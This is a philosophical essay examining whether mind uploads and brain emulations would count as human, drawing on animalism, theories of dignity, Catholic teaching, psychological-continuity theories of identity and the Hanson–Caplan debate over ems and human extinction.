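If technicians ran Ruth's emulation with no inputs, outputs or body, then on the footnote's reasoning it would lack what even basic mental operations require, so it would not be a functioning person and not be human. That conclusion may be premature, because the emulation starts with seventy years of memories and might recall the wedding or do some arithmetic before the lack of sensation damaged it. During that time it would be reasoning without being an animal, which he thinks only a spirit or God could do. Giving it a simulated body in a virtual garden would help with perception, but its simulated meals would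 not nourish anything, and a strict reader of the definition would say it was still not alive.

A robot body is harder to classify. With cameras, touch sensors and motors, the upload could perceive and act in the physical world, as the footnote requires. Charging a battery is a little like eating, a cooling fan helps keep internal conditions stable, and a robot can avoid falling downstairs. But the robot does not turn what it takes in into its own parts, as Ruth's body did with food, and it does not belong to a kind whose members reproduce. If a glass tube of helium counts as nutrition for Glog, it is unclear why a charging cable would not count for a robot. But the remark that no cat could be a robot suggests that Oderberg does not regard ordinary robots as animals. The footnote supports counting the upload as human, while the list of life functions weighs against it. A robot that rebuilt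 itself from raw materials and made offspring would satisfy both.

The definition applies most easily to an upload with a living body. Suppose a laboratory grows a human body whose brain has never been active and writes Ruth's scan into the living tissue. The being that wakes up eats, breathes and reasons, so it is a rational animal and therefore human. By this argument, it would be human even if its body were shaped like a parrot's. The case is less clear if the emulation stays on a chip and controls the body from there, because the reasoning might then belong to the emulation and not to the animal, and the definition requires one being that is both rational and an animal. Even in the clearest case, the definition establishes only that the being is human, not that it is Ruth. An animalist would say that it is a new human being with Ruth's memories.

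This argument gives no weight to ancestry, so it doesn't support calling uploads human because they come from us. A mind that engineers had designed from scratch would be just as human as Ruth's upload if it had the same body. So would a model trained on Ruth's letters, if it had come to think abstractly and not merely to talk well.

### Dignity and the kind of substance one is

Other philosophers in this tradition focus less on the word "human" than on what gives human beings their worth. In *The Nature and Basis of Human Dignity*, an essay for the US President's Council on Bioethics, Lee and George (2008) argue that dignity belongs to any substance with a rational nature. A substance here is a thing of a definite kind that exists in its own right, such as a horse but not its colour. A rational nature is a natural capacity for conceptual thought, deliberation and free choice. Every human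 being has this capacity from the beginning, though it takes months or years to develop and illness can block it. This kind-based account gives even embryos the same dignity as adults. Lee (2017) uses the same criterion to decide who has basic rights.

Lee and George argue mainly against basing worth on anything that comes in degrees. If worth depended on the capacity to suffer or the richness of one's interests, a genius would count for more than an average person, and a healthy pig for more than a newborn about to die. A rat with a slightly worse toothache than a child's would have the stronger claim to treatment. They conclude that equal dignity must rest on something that does not vary by degree, namely the kind of thing one is.

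They add that persons are not containers for valuable qualities. If they were, it would be acceptable to kill a child in order to have two later, since two children would have twice as much of whatever was valuable. They also appeal to love, which at its best lasts as long as the person does, even if the person loses a particular talent or trait.

Belonging to *Homo sapiens* guarantees a rational nature but is not the criterion. Lee and George say that if we discovered rational extraterrestrials, we would owe them full moral respect. An upload would therefore not lack dignity merely because it had no human genes. Its dignity would depend on whether the thing assembled from the scan was a substance with a rational nature or only a machine in a certain state.

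There is good reason to think that a computer running Ruth's emulation is only a machine in a certain state, since the same computer can run the emulation in the morning and a weather model in the afternoon. Its reasoning seems to be a temporary condition, like being warm, and on this account temporary conditions do not confer dignity. A defender can answer that the substance is the running program, whose nature is to think as Ruth thought. But a program can run on two machines at once, so this answer is open to Olson's objection that such things are patterns, not concrete individuals. A robot whose circuits physically embodied one emulation and could do nothing else would be a better candidate for having a rational nature, because nobody could remove the mind without rebuilding the machine.

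If an upload is a rational substance, it keeps its full dignity while it is paused, and even after damage that stops it from reasoning. Deleting it to make room for two copies would be wrong for the same reason that killing one child to have two is wrong. If it is not a rational substance, it has no such dignity, however well it argues for itself. It might still have a lesser moral claim, since Lee and George accept that people should take account of the pleasures and pains of animals.

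The comparison with embryos also has limits. An embryo with nourishment and shelter develops by its own activity, whereas a stored scan does nothing until someone runs it, so the scan is unlikely to be a being with a rational nature. Damaged copies are harder to classify. Lee and George can say that an infant whose brain injury prevents abstract thought is a rational being whose development has been blocked, because the infant is a human organism. If the scan of Ruth missed the regions needed for abstract thought, no comparable fact would settle whether the copy was an impaired rational being or an intact being of a simpler kind.

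### The body in Catholic theology

Catholic theologians appeal to the soul to explain what makes a rational animal one thing. The International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, published *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* in March 2026 with the approval of Pope Leo XIV. The document describes the immortal soul as what "unifies and organises matter into a living body", which implies that the soul could not move from one vehicle to another. It treats the body as essential to a person's identity and rejects any division of the human being into a mind and a body that the mind merely uses.

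The International Theological Commission's document never mentions uploading by name. It comes closest in a passage on the dangers of digital culture, which describes the idea that self-awareness is a series of pieces of information that people could transfer to media more durable than flesh. Elsewhere it says that computers store data but do not remember. It criticizes transhumanism more broadly for seeing the body as an obstacle, seeking individual immortality through technology, and reducing a person to a stream of enhanced experience. It compares this outlook to ancient Gnosticism, which promised to free people from their bodies. But it also welcomes medical advances and asks only that enhancement keep the good of the human being as its goal. Nothing in it suggests that the devices in Ruth's brain would have stopped her being human.

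The implications for an upload have to be inferred. If the soul organises a living body, it is not a pattern of connections that a scanner could record, so copying Ruth's brain would not move her soul. The International Theological Commission also repeats the teaching that each new personal being requires a direct act of God. A theologian could therefore say that the upload has no soul, or that God has given it one and it is a new creature. The document does not discuss the second possibility, which is hard to apply to a computer because the document refers to a *living* body. It would be easier to accept for the body grown in a laboratory. The being that woke in that body would presumably have its own soul and be a new human being who remembered Ruth's life.

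The theologians hope for life after death through the resurrection of the body, which saves the whole human being, whereas an upload would preserve Ruth's memories and leave her body behind. They also stress that each of us begins as someone's child, with a life given by others rather than manufactured, while the upload would remember a childhood it had not had.

*Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), an encyclical on artificial intelligence issued in May, discusses transhumanism and posthumanism under the heading "What must not be lost". In *Magnifica e ferita*, Spadaro (2026) reads it as a document about algorithms that culminates in the flesh, because it centres on the Christian belief that God became a human being with a body.

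Some arguments for the importance of the body do not depend on religious belief. Žalec's case in *The Plausibility of Mind Uploading* (2025) is mostly philosophical, though he also notes that uploading is in tension with any theology that makes mind and body an inseparable unity, and asks how many copies of one person could correspond to the image of God. He argues against functionalism, on which uploading relies, saying that consciousness depends on metabolism and the body's regulation of itself, and that nobody has evidence of consciousness without them. He borrows John Searle's comparison with photosynthesis, which a computer can simulate without producing any sugar.

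Nobody has run an emulation of a human brain, so we would lack evidence whether or not an emulation could be conscious. The comparison with sugar holds only if thinking is like making a substance. Thinking may be more like adding, and a computer that simulates adding two numbers does add them.

Žalec also appeals to the "lived body", the body as we experience it from within. Following Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he holds that consciousness depends on the lived body and does not merely use it as a tool, and he finds it hard to see how anyone could upload it. However, his own examples suggest that the lived body can include more than flesh. Amputees feel pain in limbs they no longer have, and he cites Lucy Osler's view that prostheses and even text messages can be part of the lived body. If so, we need a further reason to deny that a robot or a simulated body could be part of it too. Žalec makes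 a good case that an upload needs some sort of body, but a weaker case that the body must be biological.

### Whether metabolism matters

Suppose that Ruth's upload, in its robot, and Ruth's sister reason equally well, keep their promises and grieve for the same people, but the sister digests food while the upload plugs itself in. Critics of the rational-animal view can fairly ask why digestion should matter to dignity. Lee and George make the question more pressing by pointing out that wheat, like every living thing, can flourish or fail, and that this is not a plausible reason to give it rights. If being alive does not give wheat dignity, it is hard to see why a being that reasons should have less dignity because it is not alive.

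Defenders can reply that a rational upload would not have less dignity. The International Theological Commission appeals to the classical definition of a person as an individual substance of a rational nature, which does not mention animals. Christian tradition has long recognised persons who are not animals. Oderberg accepts a hierarchy in which angels rank above human beings and God above angels, and neither angels nor God metabolise. On this reply, a rational upload that was not an animal would be a person of another kind, with a dignity at least equal to ours. This answers the objection, but it makes membership of humanity much less important, since a being could be outside humanity and still have everything that human dignity is supposed to secure.

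Metabolism might also matter as a sign that something is a single thing. An organism maintains itself by replacing its own matter, while a computer is an arrangement of parts that people assemble and maintain. If only self-maintaining things are substances, the upload has no nature of its own and so no rational nature. This is more plausible than treating digestion as valuable in itself. But it implies that an upload could understand that someone was about to delete it, fear this and beg them to stop, and still lack dignity because of how its parts hold together. If Ruth's daughter had talked to the upload every week for ten years, she would probably not stop loving it on hearing this argument. A defender of this view would have to say that she loved something that only seemed to be a person.

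The remaining reply denies that the upload and the sister could be equal. Perhaps abstract thought requires sensation, and sensation requires a living body, so no machine without a metabolism could reason. Oderberg's footnote suggests something like this, and Žalec argues for a similar claim about consciousness. If the reply is right, metabolism matters because thinking depends on it. But the definition of a human being as a rational animal gives no reason to believe this claim about what brains and machines can do. If an emulation in an ordinary robot went on to talk, plan and solve new problems as Ruth had, supporters of the reply would have to say either that the robot was alive or that it only appeared to reason.

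## The view that a person who survives uploading stays human

Ruth at seventy shared little of her matter with the baby she had once been, but nobody doubted that she was still human. She was the same person, and the baby was human. The same reasoning might apply to her upload:

1. The upload is the same person as Ruth, who was human.
2. Whoever is human stays human for as long as they exist.
3. So the upload is human.

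The argument requires "the same person" to mean strict identity, so that "Ruth" and "the upload" name one individual. If they do, and if anyone who is human at one time is human for as long as they exist, then the upload is human. It does not need genes or a metabolism, because the argument uses "human" in its metaphysical sense.

The difficulty for this view is that the usual reasons for believing a person can survive uploading are also reasons for doubting that being human is essential to them. If a person can live on as software, being an organism was never essential to them, and it is hard to see why being human would be.

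### Survival as psychological continuity

Most people who accept the first premise hold a psychological theory of personal identity descended from Locke's. On such a theory, someone at a later time is Ruth if they are psychologically continuous with her. The upload remembers the wedding because Ruth's brain stored the memory and the scan copied it, so it seems to qualify.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known test of this theory. A traveller presses a green button, and a scanner on Earth destroys his body while recording the state of every cell. A machine on Mars then builds an exact copy out of new atoms, and the copy wakes up remembering pressing the button. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers cited by Chalmers, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31 per cent thought he dies. Among those who favoured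 a psychological theory, 67 per cent chose survival. The survey did not cover uploading, in which the copy is also made of a different kind of material.

Chalmers thinks the case for survival is stronger when the change is gradual. Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same work. After one month he is surely still Dave, and no later month brings a bigger change. Identity is transitive (if *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* = *c*), so the wholly silicon Dave of month 100 is the same person as the original Dave. Anyone who disagrees has to pick a month in which he died. If the steps shrink to single neurons, they have to accept that replacing one neuron can kill a person.

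Arguments of this form are risky, because the same reasoning would prove that a single grain of sand is still a heap. A critic can say that survival comes in degrees and that Dave gradually ceases to exist over the hundred months. Chalmers answers that our brains also replace their matter over the years, so the critic needs to explain why we survive that. He also argues from consciousness. If Dave stays awake throughout, swapping one neuron does not interrupt his stream of consciousness, so a single stream runs from beginning to end, and a single stream belongs to a single person. This argument is better because it identifies something that lasts through the process, but it assumes that silicon can sustain consciousness, which biological theorists deny.

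Neither argument covers Ruth, who was dead before the scan began. To address cases like hers, Chalmers imagines speeding up the replacement from years to hours to seconds, until the whole brain is replaced at once, and asks at what point the person would die rather than survive. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan.

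The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider argue in the opposite direction. They see considerable reason to doubt that anyone would survive instant uploading, and they think gradual uploading raises exactly the same issues, so they are pessimistic about both. If the two procedures are equivalent, we still can't infer from that alone whether people survive both or neither.

Gradual and all-at-once uploading may differ, however. A ship whose owners replace its planks over many years is plausibly the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch is plausibly a new one. Chalmers considers this the pessimist's best reply, because it makes the intermediate stages essential. If it is right, Ruth would have had a better chance of surviving had she begun the replacement while healthy. Trying the procedure would not settle the question, because the software would report having survived either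 way. According to an article in Nautilus, people who enhance themselves might end their lives without knowing it.

### A brain replaced layer by layer

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec described a version of gradual uploading, which Shores recounts in *Misbehaving Machines* (2011). The patient stays awake while a surgeon opens the top of her skull. Instruments record the neurons in a thin surface layer of the brain, and a computer builds a model of the layer and refines it until it behaves like the neurons. The machine then briefly overrides the layer and lets the model take over. If the patient feels no difference, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next. When the skull is empty, the machine disconnects, the body dies, and the emulation carries on in a robot.

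Moravec thinks the patient survives because a person is a pattern and a process, and the rest is "mere jelly". Olson's objection to treating people as patterns also applies to Moravec's view. But a defender of the procedure doesn't have to accept that view, since a psychological theory of personal identity also implies that the patient survives.

Suppose Ruth had undergone this operation at sixty. She would have been a hybrid for most of it. On the organism view, she survives as long as her living body does. On the continuity view, she survives as long as her psychology continues, and she is biologically human while she has a living human body.

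| Brain replaced | Ruth's condition | Organism view | Continuity view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Living body; a computer does a little of her thinking | Ruth, a human animal with a prosthesis | Ruth, biologically human |
| 50% | Living body; the upper half of her brain is gone | Ruth, a human animal with half a brain | Ruth, biologically human |
| 90% | Living body; little remains except the brainstem | Ruth, a human animal that depends on a machine to think | Ruth, biologically human |
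| 100%, disconnected | Dead body; the emulation runs a robot | Ruth is dead, and the robot is not her | Ruth, no longer biologically human |

The first two stages raise few problems. Surgeons have removed an entire cerebral hemisphere from some patients, who went on living as the same human beings. In a proposal discussed on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog, the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe would reach the halfway stage by a different route. He would connect one living hemisphere to an artificial one through an artificial version of the bundle of fibres that normally joins the two hemispheres, hoping that consciousness would merge across them.

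The organism view faces a difficulty once 90 per cent of the brain has been replaced. Moravec's surgeon works from the top down, so the brainstem, which controls breathing, is replaced last. The human animal can still breathe but has almost no brain left, yet the patient is talking to the surgeon. An animalist could say that the animal is thinking with a machine, as people do sums with pencil and paper. But this machine does nearly all the thinking and could continue if the animal died. The animalist could instead say that a second thinker has appeared, but it is hard to say which layer's replacement brought it into existence.

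At the last stage, the organism dies because it is disconnected from the devices, not because the final neurons are lost. Suppose the devices had stayed inside Ruth's skull and kept her body breathing, eating and ageing. On the continuity view, she would be a biologically human person with an artificial brain. Animalists might disagree about whether her body was still a living organism. Many legal systems treat a body as dead when its whole brain has permanently stopped working, but hers would have a working brain that was not made of cells. Animalists who counted her body as a living organism would have to count it as human.

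Whether a hybrid is human does not depend on how much of the brain surgeons have replaced. On both views, the hybrid is biologically human while the body lives. The views differ on whether Ruth dies when the body does.

### Two copies at once

Suppose the laboratory runs Ruth's scan on two robots, one in Leeds and one in Lisbon, and both wake up asking for her daughter. If both are Ruth, they are the same individual, because two things identical to a third are identical to each other. But one might be asleep while the other is out shopping. If only one is Ruth, nothing about the two robots explains which. If neither is, the first premise is false of both, although the Leeds robot seems to have everything it would have had if the Lisbon robot had never existed.

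Many psychological theorists choose the third answer and add a rule that continuity is identity only when it does not branch. Closest-continuer theories similarly hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. A living original would be closer than a copy, but if there were two equal copies, neither would be closest. On both views, whether the robot in Leeds is Ruth, and so whether the argument makes it human, depends on whether a technician in Lisbon has pressed a button. Chalmers notes that some people will find it unacceptable for a person's survival to depend on outside facts like this.

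Parfit's solution is to care less about identity. Gasser (2022), in *Personale Identität, Verkörperung und Personentransfers*, explains Parfit's reasoning with a teletransporter that malfunctions and makes two copies of a traveller. If it had made only one, the traveller would have survived. He has the same relation to each of the two copies as he would have had to a single copy, so he has lost nothing that ordinary survival contains. Parfit concludes that it is irrational to regard division as nearly as bad as death, and that "Which of them will be me?" is an empty question. He holds that continuity is what matters, and that a person can have it with two successors at once.

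If Parfit is right, Ruth had good reason to welcome the upload whether or not it was her, but this does not support the argument that the upload is human, because that argument requires the upload to be Ruth. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* describes a related problem for transhumanists, who say that people could survive uploading because identity consists only of psychological or physical patterns. But their usual reason for wanting to survive depends on identity being more than these patterns, since Parfit argues that survival matters only if it is more.

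Michael Cerullo still uses the word "identity" but holds that identity can branch. He proposes that consciousness continues in anything that preserves at least half of the original mind's psychological structure, so Ruth's consciousness would continue in both robots. His main evidence comes from patients whose surgeons cut most of the connections between the brain's two hemispheres to treat epilepsy. He thinks one consciousness became two in these patients, each continuous with the original. This evidence is open to dispute, and Shores describes such patients as having kept a unified consciousness.

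Cerullo also imagines a machine that switches the work of a brain back and forth between neurons and artificial replacements every 30 milliseconds. If neurons alone could preserve identity, new conscious subjects would keep appearing within a single moment of experience, without affecting what the person said or did. He finds this absurd. A critic can reply that a new subject with all the person's memories could not notice that it was new. And even if Cerullo is right that one person can continue as two, this continuation is not strict identity, so not everything true of the original is automatically true of the two.

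Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, thinks both sides are partly right. If a page contains the word "the" twenty times, it has twenty *tokens* of a single *type*. *Hamlet* is also a type, so people can still read it even though Shakespeare's manuscript is lost. Walker thinks persons are types too. On his view, slicing Ruth's brain destroyed a token, as bodily theories imply, but the type continues in every copy, so there can be two Ruths just as there can be two paperbacks of *Hamlet*.

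He uses this to explain why people's reactions vary between cases. Most of the students and friends he asked would not enter Parfit's teletransporter, which would only save them a few weeks in a spaceship. He then asked people to imagine that they will have a severe stroke within hours. Aliens can make a replica with healthy arteries, but will let only one of the two bodies live. Most preferred that the replica live. On his account, they were willing to give up the token when the type would otherwise be seriously damaged.

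The stroke case shows what people value, but they could value the replica even if it isn't them. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* applies the account of types and tokens to legal and moral responsibility. Walker also argues on practical grounds that if the law tied identity to the body, a murderer could step into a replicator and emerge as a new person with no crimes to answer for. This may be a good reason for courts to treat a copy as the criminal, but it is weaker evidence that the copy is the same person.

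Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, which could have many instances, as a book has many copies. The leading theories of personal identity treat the mind as a concrete individual, so he thinks they cannot allow uploading, and he concludes that Chalmers's defence of it is unsound. Walker avoids this criticism because he accepts that persons are abstract types. But human beings digest food and grow old, and abstract types do neither, so only a particular instance of a person can be biologically human. A paperback and an audiobook of *Hamlet* have the same plot, although only the paperback is made of paper. Walker's account would therefore make an upload human only if being human is a feature of the type, like the plot, rather than of a particular instance, like the paper.

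### Whether someone can stop being human

Even if the upload really is Ruth, who lost consciousness in a hospital bed and woke up in a robot, the conclusion still depends on the second premise. Ruth was once a child and is still the same person, but she is no longer a child, because "child" names a phase that people go through. "Dog" seems different, because a dog can stop being a puppy but presumably cannot stop being a dog and still exist. The second premise is true only if "human" is like "dog" in this respect.

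Animalists can say that being human is essential to Ruth, but they deny that she could wake up in a robot. Anyone who accepts that she did must hold that she outlived her organism, and so stopped being human in the biological sense. Nobody can therefore consistently hold both that Ruth survived uploading and that she is essentially human in that sense.

Gasser draws the same conclusion. He distinguishes the human being from the person, much as Locke did. He thinks that if someone survived a transfer but no longer had a biological body, she would still be the same person but presumably not a human being.

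Lynne Rudder Baker's theory of persons, the "constitution view", allows for this. In *Material Persons and the Doctrine of Resurrection*, Baker presents it as an alternative both to animalism and to the belief that we are immaterial souls. She holds that we are material beings constituted by our bodies but not identical to them. In *Our Place in Nature*, she compares this to the way a piece of paper constitutes a dollar bill when someone prints it in the right way under the right authority. The bill is something new, although it is in the same place as the paper.

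Baker (2009), in *Persons and the Extended-Mind Thesis*, distinguishes a person from her body by how long each can last. The body is an organism, which exists as long as it maintains certain biological functions, while the person exists as long as she has her first-person perspective. In its mature form, this perspective is the ability to think of oneself as oneself, as someone does when she wonders how she will die. On this view, Ruth could outlive her body if something else came to constitute her.

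Baker also contrasts "person" with "wife". A new wife already existed and has gained a property, but a new person is a new being. Ruth could stop being a wife and still exist, but she could not stop being a person and still exist. On this theory, having a human body is more like being a wife, because Ruth could lose that body and still exist. Baker describes a human person as a being with a first-person perspective whose body is human, and says the same person could have a human body at one time and a bionic one at another, so Ruth in her robot is still a person but not a human person.

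Baker's own wording is more cautious. She writes that after enough implants a "(formerly?) human person" might have a wholly bionic body, and her question mark leaves open whether that person is still human. Part of the difficulty is that "human being" can name either a psychological or a biological kind in ordinary language, according to Baker's *Human persons* (2007). She tries to avoid the term, and uses it only to mean human persons.

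Baker's theory also doesn't guarantee that the upload is Ruth. The upload would need Ruth's first-person perspective, and a perfect copy of her memories might come with a new perspective instead. Two robots could each have a first-person perspective, but they could not both have Ruth's, or they would be one person. Baker is more confident about replacing parts of an existing body than about building a new one. She says she does not know whether an all-bionic body made from scratch could ever constitute a person, and the robot that houses Ruth's upload is close to that case.

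The theory applies more easily to hybrids. Baker counts a device as part of someone's body only if it works together with the other parts and is permanently in or on the body. A cochlear implant qualifies, but a computer across the room does not, even if the person controls it by thought, so a computer beside Moravec's operating table is not part of Ruth's body. At 90 per cent replacement, her body is still the human organism, although most of her thinking happens outside it. If the devices were inside her skull, they would become part of her, and her body could gradually become artificial. She would still need a body. Tomasetta, who criticizes Baker's theory in *We Are Not, Fundamentally, Persons*, notes that it implies nobody could survive the sudden disappearance of all bodies. Since Baker defines a person's body as whatever constitutes that person, a computer running the emulation might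 count as a body.

A defender of the second premise could use "human" for the psychological kind that Baker mentions. But a person can lose a human psychology as well as a human body. Chalmers thinks a person could survive the replacement of her whole cognitive architecture if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable continuity at each stage. By the end, Ruth might no longer think or feel in any way that a psychologist would recognise as human. She would still be the same person, but no longer human in the psychological sense. The more change people can survive under a theory of identity, the harder it is to maintain that they can never stop being human.

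The definition of humans as rational animals is more promising, because its supporters think that nothing can lose its nature and still exist. But by that definition, whether the upload is human depends on its reason and its body after the move, not on whether it is Ruth.

Defining "human" by origin makes the second premise true. If being human means having begun life as a human organism, nobody can stop being human, just as someone born in Dublin remains Dublin-born wherever they live. So if the upload is Ruth, it is human. Ruth's daughter might care a great deal that the person in the robot once gave birth to her. But the definition depends only on a fact about the past, so Ruth would still meet it after any amount of enhancement. It also excludes anyone who was never an embryo, including a perfect copy of Ruth that is not her.

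### Copies that continue Ruth without being her

The robots in Leeds and Lisbon may both be copies of this sort. If identity cannot branch, neither of them is Ruth, so the fact that she was human does not make them human. The same is true of a single upload if people cannot survive a scan. To count these copies as human, a defender could replace identity with continuity in both premises:

1. The copy is psychologically continuous with Ruth, who was human.
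2. Whatever is psychologically continuous with a human is human.
3. So the copy is human.

The new second premise is much less obvious than the old one. Continuity does pass some things from Ruth to a copy, such as her memory of the wedding and perhaps her duty to keep a promise, but it does not pass on her blood group. The two sides disagree about whether being human is more like the memory or the blood group. If being human is a matter of psychology, the copy is human because of how it thinks, and a mind that thought the same way without any connection to Ruth would be human too. If being human requires a living body, continuity cannot provide one.

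Continuity also comes in degrees. Gasser imagines a faulty replicator that makes one exact copy of a traveller and another that matches him only 75 per cent. If humanity were passed on through continuity, the second copy might be less human than the first, or there would have to be a justifiable cut-off. Long chains of copies raise a different problem. If each copy made the next with a few changes, each could be strongly continuous with the one before it while the last had nothing in common with Ruth. The new premise, applied at each step, would still imply that the last copy was human.

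People usually become human by being born to humans, not by being identical to, or psychologically continuous with, someone who already was. Ruth's daughter, for example, is human because she is Ruth's child. A copy made from a scan of Ruth might have a similar claim even if it is not Ruth, if being made that way is enough like being born to her.

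## The view that uploads are humanity's descendants

People who think Ruth's upload belongs to humanity can hold that view even if the upload is someone new. They can call it her offspring and say that it belongs because it came from her, as her daughter did.

Some people in the technology industry already talk about uploading as a replacement for having children. In *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, Spinney (2026) reports a researcher's account of a Silicon Valley dinner party where all the guests worked in AI. The host told them they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, since they could upload their consciousnesses instead.

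### From mind children to ems

The phrase "mind children" comes from Moravec's 1988 book of that name. Moravec argues that humans inherit through culture as well as genes, and that culture still depends on humans to continue. He predicts that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture will pass directly from one generation of machines to the next. He calls this a genetic takeover and says it will leave our DNA "out of a job".

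The children in the title of Moravec's *Mind Children* are robots, not uploads. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) turns to uploading because he finds it disappointing that "our artificial progeny" might upstage us. A surgeon would replace the brain layer by layer, which would let living people join in. On this account, an uploaded person is one of the parents, who uploads to keep up with the robot children.

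Moravec doesn't claim that the children are human either. He expects them to usurp the human race, which they could hardly do if they were part of it. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of the book, Leithauser reads Moravec as adding a division to the tree of life, between organic and inorganic life, that is deeper than the one between plants and animals. Ruth would then be more closely related to a plant than to her robot descendants. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky also used the phrase "mind children" in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), where he imagined them thinking a million times faster than we do.

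In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes uploads as humanity's descendants. He assumes that brain emulations, which he calls ems, have become cheap, and uses standard economics and social science to predict how they would live. Ems do most of the work, for wages near subsistence, and crowd into a few hot, dense cities. Biological humans live comfortably on the margins. The economy doubles every few weeks, and the era lasts only a year or two. Hanson says the book shows readers how strange their descendants may be, and adds that ems are no stranger than we would seem to our ancestors. But we and our forager ancestors are both *Homo sapiens*, so the comparison shows only that strangeness does not disqualify ems as descendants.

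### Caplan and Hanson on human extinction

Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan criticised the book on Econlib in June 2016. Hanson had advised readers to stop reading if they saw no point in imagining their descendants' lives. Caplan replied that he regarded the biological humans as his descendants, and he believed almost everyone else would too. He accused Hanson of claiming to leave the philosophy of mind aside while assuming throughout that ems are as human as anyone. His evidence was that the book has very little about biological humans.

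In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson treated this as a complaint about language and emphasis. He said that a book would be unreadable if it kept replacing "people" with "machines that act like humans", and that very little happens to biological humans during the em era. Caplan found the second point bizarre. In his Bet On It post *The Age of Em*, he noted that these humans would become fabulously rich people of leisure almost overnight, and asked how happy they would be and how many children they would have.

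Caplan then asked Hanson, on Econlib (2016), to rate three things from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise). Hanson said his personal values should not affect anyone's judgement of the book, but he answered, taking the questions to be about the value of the entire future.

| What Caplan asked about | What Hanson rated | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Earth as it currently exists | Humans continue without any AI until they naturally go extinct | 2 |
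| The age of em as the book describes it | Civilisation reaches ems and has a decent chance of continuing further | 5 |
| The age of em if it ends in human extinction within a year | The same, but biological humans go extinct a year later | 4.9 |

On these numbers, reaching the em stage adds 3 points, and losing every biological human subtracts only 0.1. Caplan's last question was about "human extinction", but Hanson answered about "biological humans". If ems are another kind of human, Hanson gave the 4.9 rating to the end of one branch of humanity.

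Caplan wrote on Econlib (2016) that he had expected and feared this. He was sure that in practice Hanson would be horrified to see robots wipe out everyone he knew, and he could not understand why Hanson saw no need to reconcile that horror with his optimism about the distant future. Caplan was not worried that this would happen, but he said that if it did, it would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and "an infinite population of ems would not mitigate this unparalleled disaster."

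Hanson replied twice in the comments. He said that Caplan's horror made sense only to people who think that nothing can be conscious or have moral value unless it contains many atoms with exactly eight protons (oxygen). He called this a "bizarrely numerological moral theory". He also denied being indifferent, arguing that if the whole future is enormously valuable, a fall from 5 to 4.9 is a huge harm.

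The point about size is correct, since 2 per cent of an enormous amount is still enormous. But Caplan objected to letting ems make up for the loss at all. Hanson does allow this, since he rates a future in which every biological human dies within a year of ems arriving at 4.9, and one in which humans live out their natural span without AI at 2.

### How much of the dispute is about consciousness

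Hanson writes in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that Caplan does not think robots can be conscious. In a summary of his criticisms on Econlib, Caplan asked why mere simulations would be conscious. If ems feel nothing, an infinite number of them may be worth no more than an infinite number of empty houses, so his remark about an infinite population does not depend on a theory of who is human. He also conceded that Hanson's lack of interest in biological humans "makes sense if ems are literally conscious", but not otherwise.

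Some of the dispute would remain even if they agreed about consciousness. A reader commenting on Caplan's post imagined that everyone wakes up tomorrow inside a computer, mentally just as before, with robot bodies available at negligible cost. If these people are conscious and are the same people who went to bed, then nobody has died or lost the ability to feel, but no living *Homo sapiens* remains. Anyone who still finds this terrible must care about the species, or about bodily life, for its own sake. If it doesn't trouble them, they were probably worried about consciousness or about people dying.

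Caplan's question combined all of these worries. When he pictured robots killing everyone Hanson knew, he appealed to the deaths of particular people, which would be dreadful even if conscious and fully human successors replaced them. Hanson's reply about protons addresses none of this, because someone can believe that ems are conscious and still grieve for the dead.

Caplan's remark about his descendants is different because it concerns who counts as one of us. He also predicted on Econlib (2016) that most people, and therefore their legal systems, would not see ems as "human". Hanson answered in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either see ems as human and expect decent treatment, or die against their will. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson took Caplan to expect people to have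 about as much sympathy for ems as for mammals. Most people think mammals can feel, so Caplan's prediction could come true even if everyone agreed that ems were conscious.

The two men probably judge extinction differently mostly because they disagree about whether ems are conscious. Their dispute over the word "descendants" is separate, since Caplan could accept that an em suffers and still deny that it is his great-grandchild.

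### Hanson's wider sense of "descendant"

Hanson later extended his claim to AI systems not copied from a brain, writing in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants". He defines a person's genes as whatever parts of the person code for their behaviour and that of their descendants, and argues that in humans most of these have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He concludes that AIs will carry our genes, because people are now giving them human tendencies such as laughter, friendship and a taste for law, and AIs will pass these on to the AIs they help to build. He thinks fighting them for being strange would be an evolutionary mistake, since natural selection favours creatures that indulge their descendants.

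He compares people who fear AI to someone who wants to keep everyone on Earth because space is bigger and the people living there might one day dominate. That policy does look foolish, but the settlers would be our children and grandchildren in the ordinary sense. The comparison therefore persuades only people who already accept that AIs are our descendants too.

On Memetics' *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) argues that Hanson misses a basic distinction. There is certainly a difference between someone's genetic ancestors and their teachers. A piano teacher may permanently shape how a pupil plays, and the pupil may pass those habits on to others, but this doesn't make any of them the teacher's biological descendants.

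In Overcoming Bias' *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson defends his use of "descendant" as a technical term in the general theory of Darwinian selection, where DNA is only a special case. When things tend to cause similar future things with the same tendency, selection favours that tendency, and the similar future things are descendants. He accepts some odd consequences. If someone kicks a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, those pebbles are the person's descendants, though not valuable ones, because they share few features with the person and soon stop moving. A novel is a descendant of its author, and so are other authors who read it and write similar novels.

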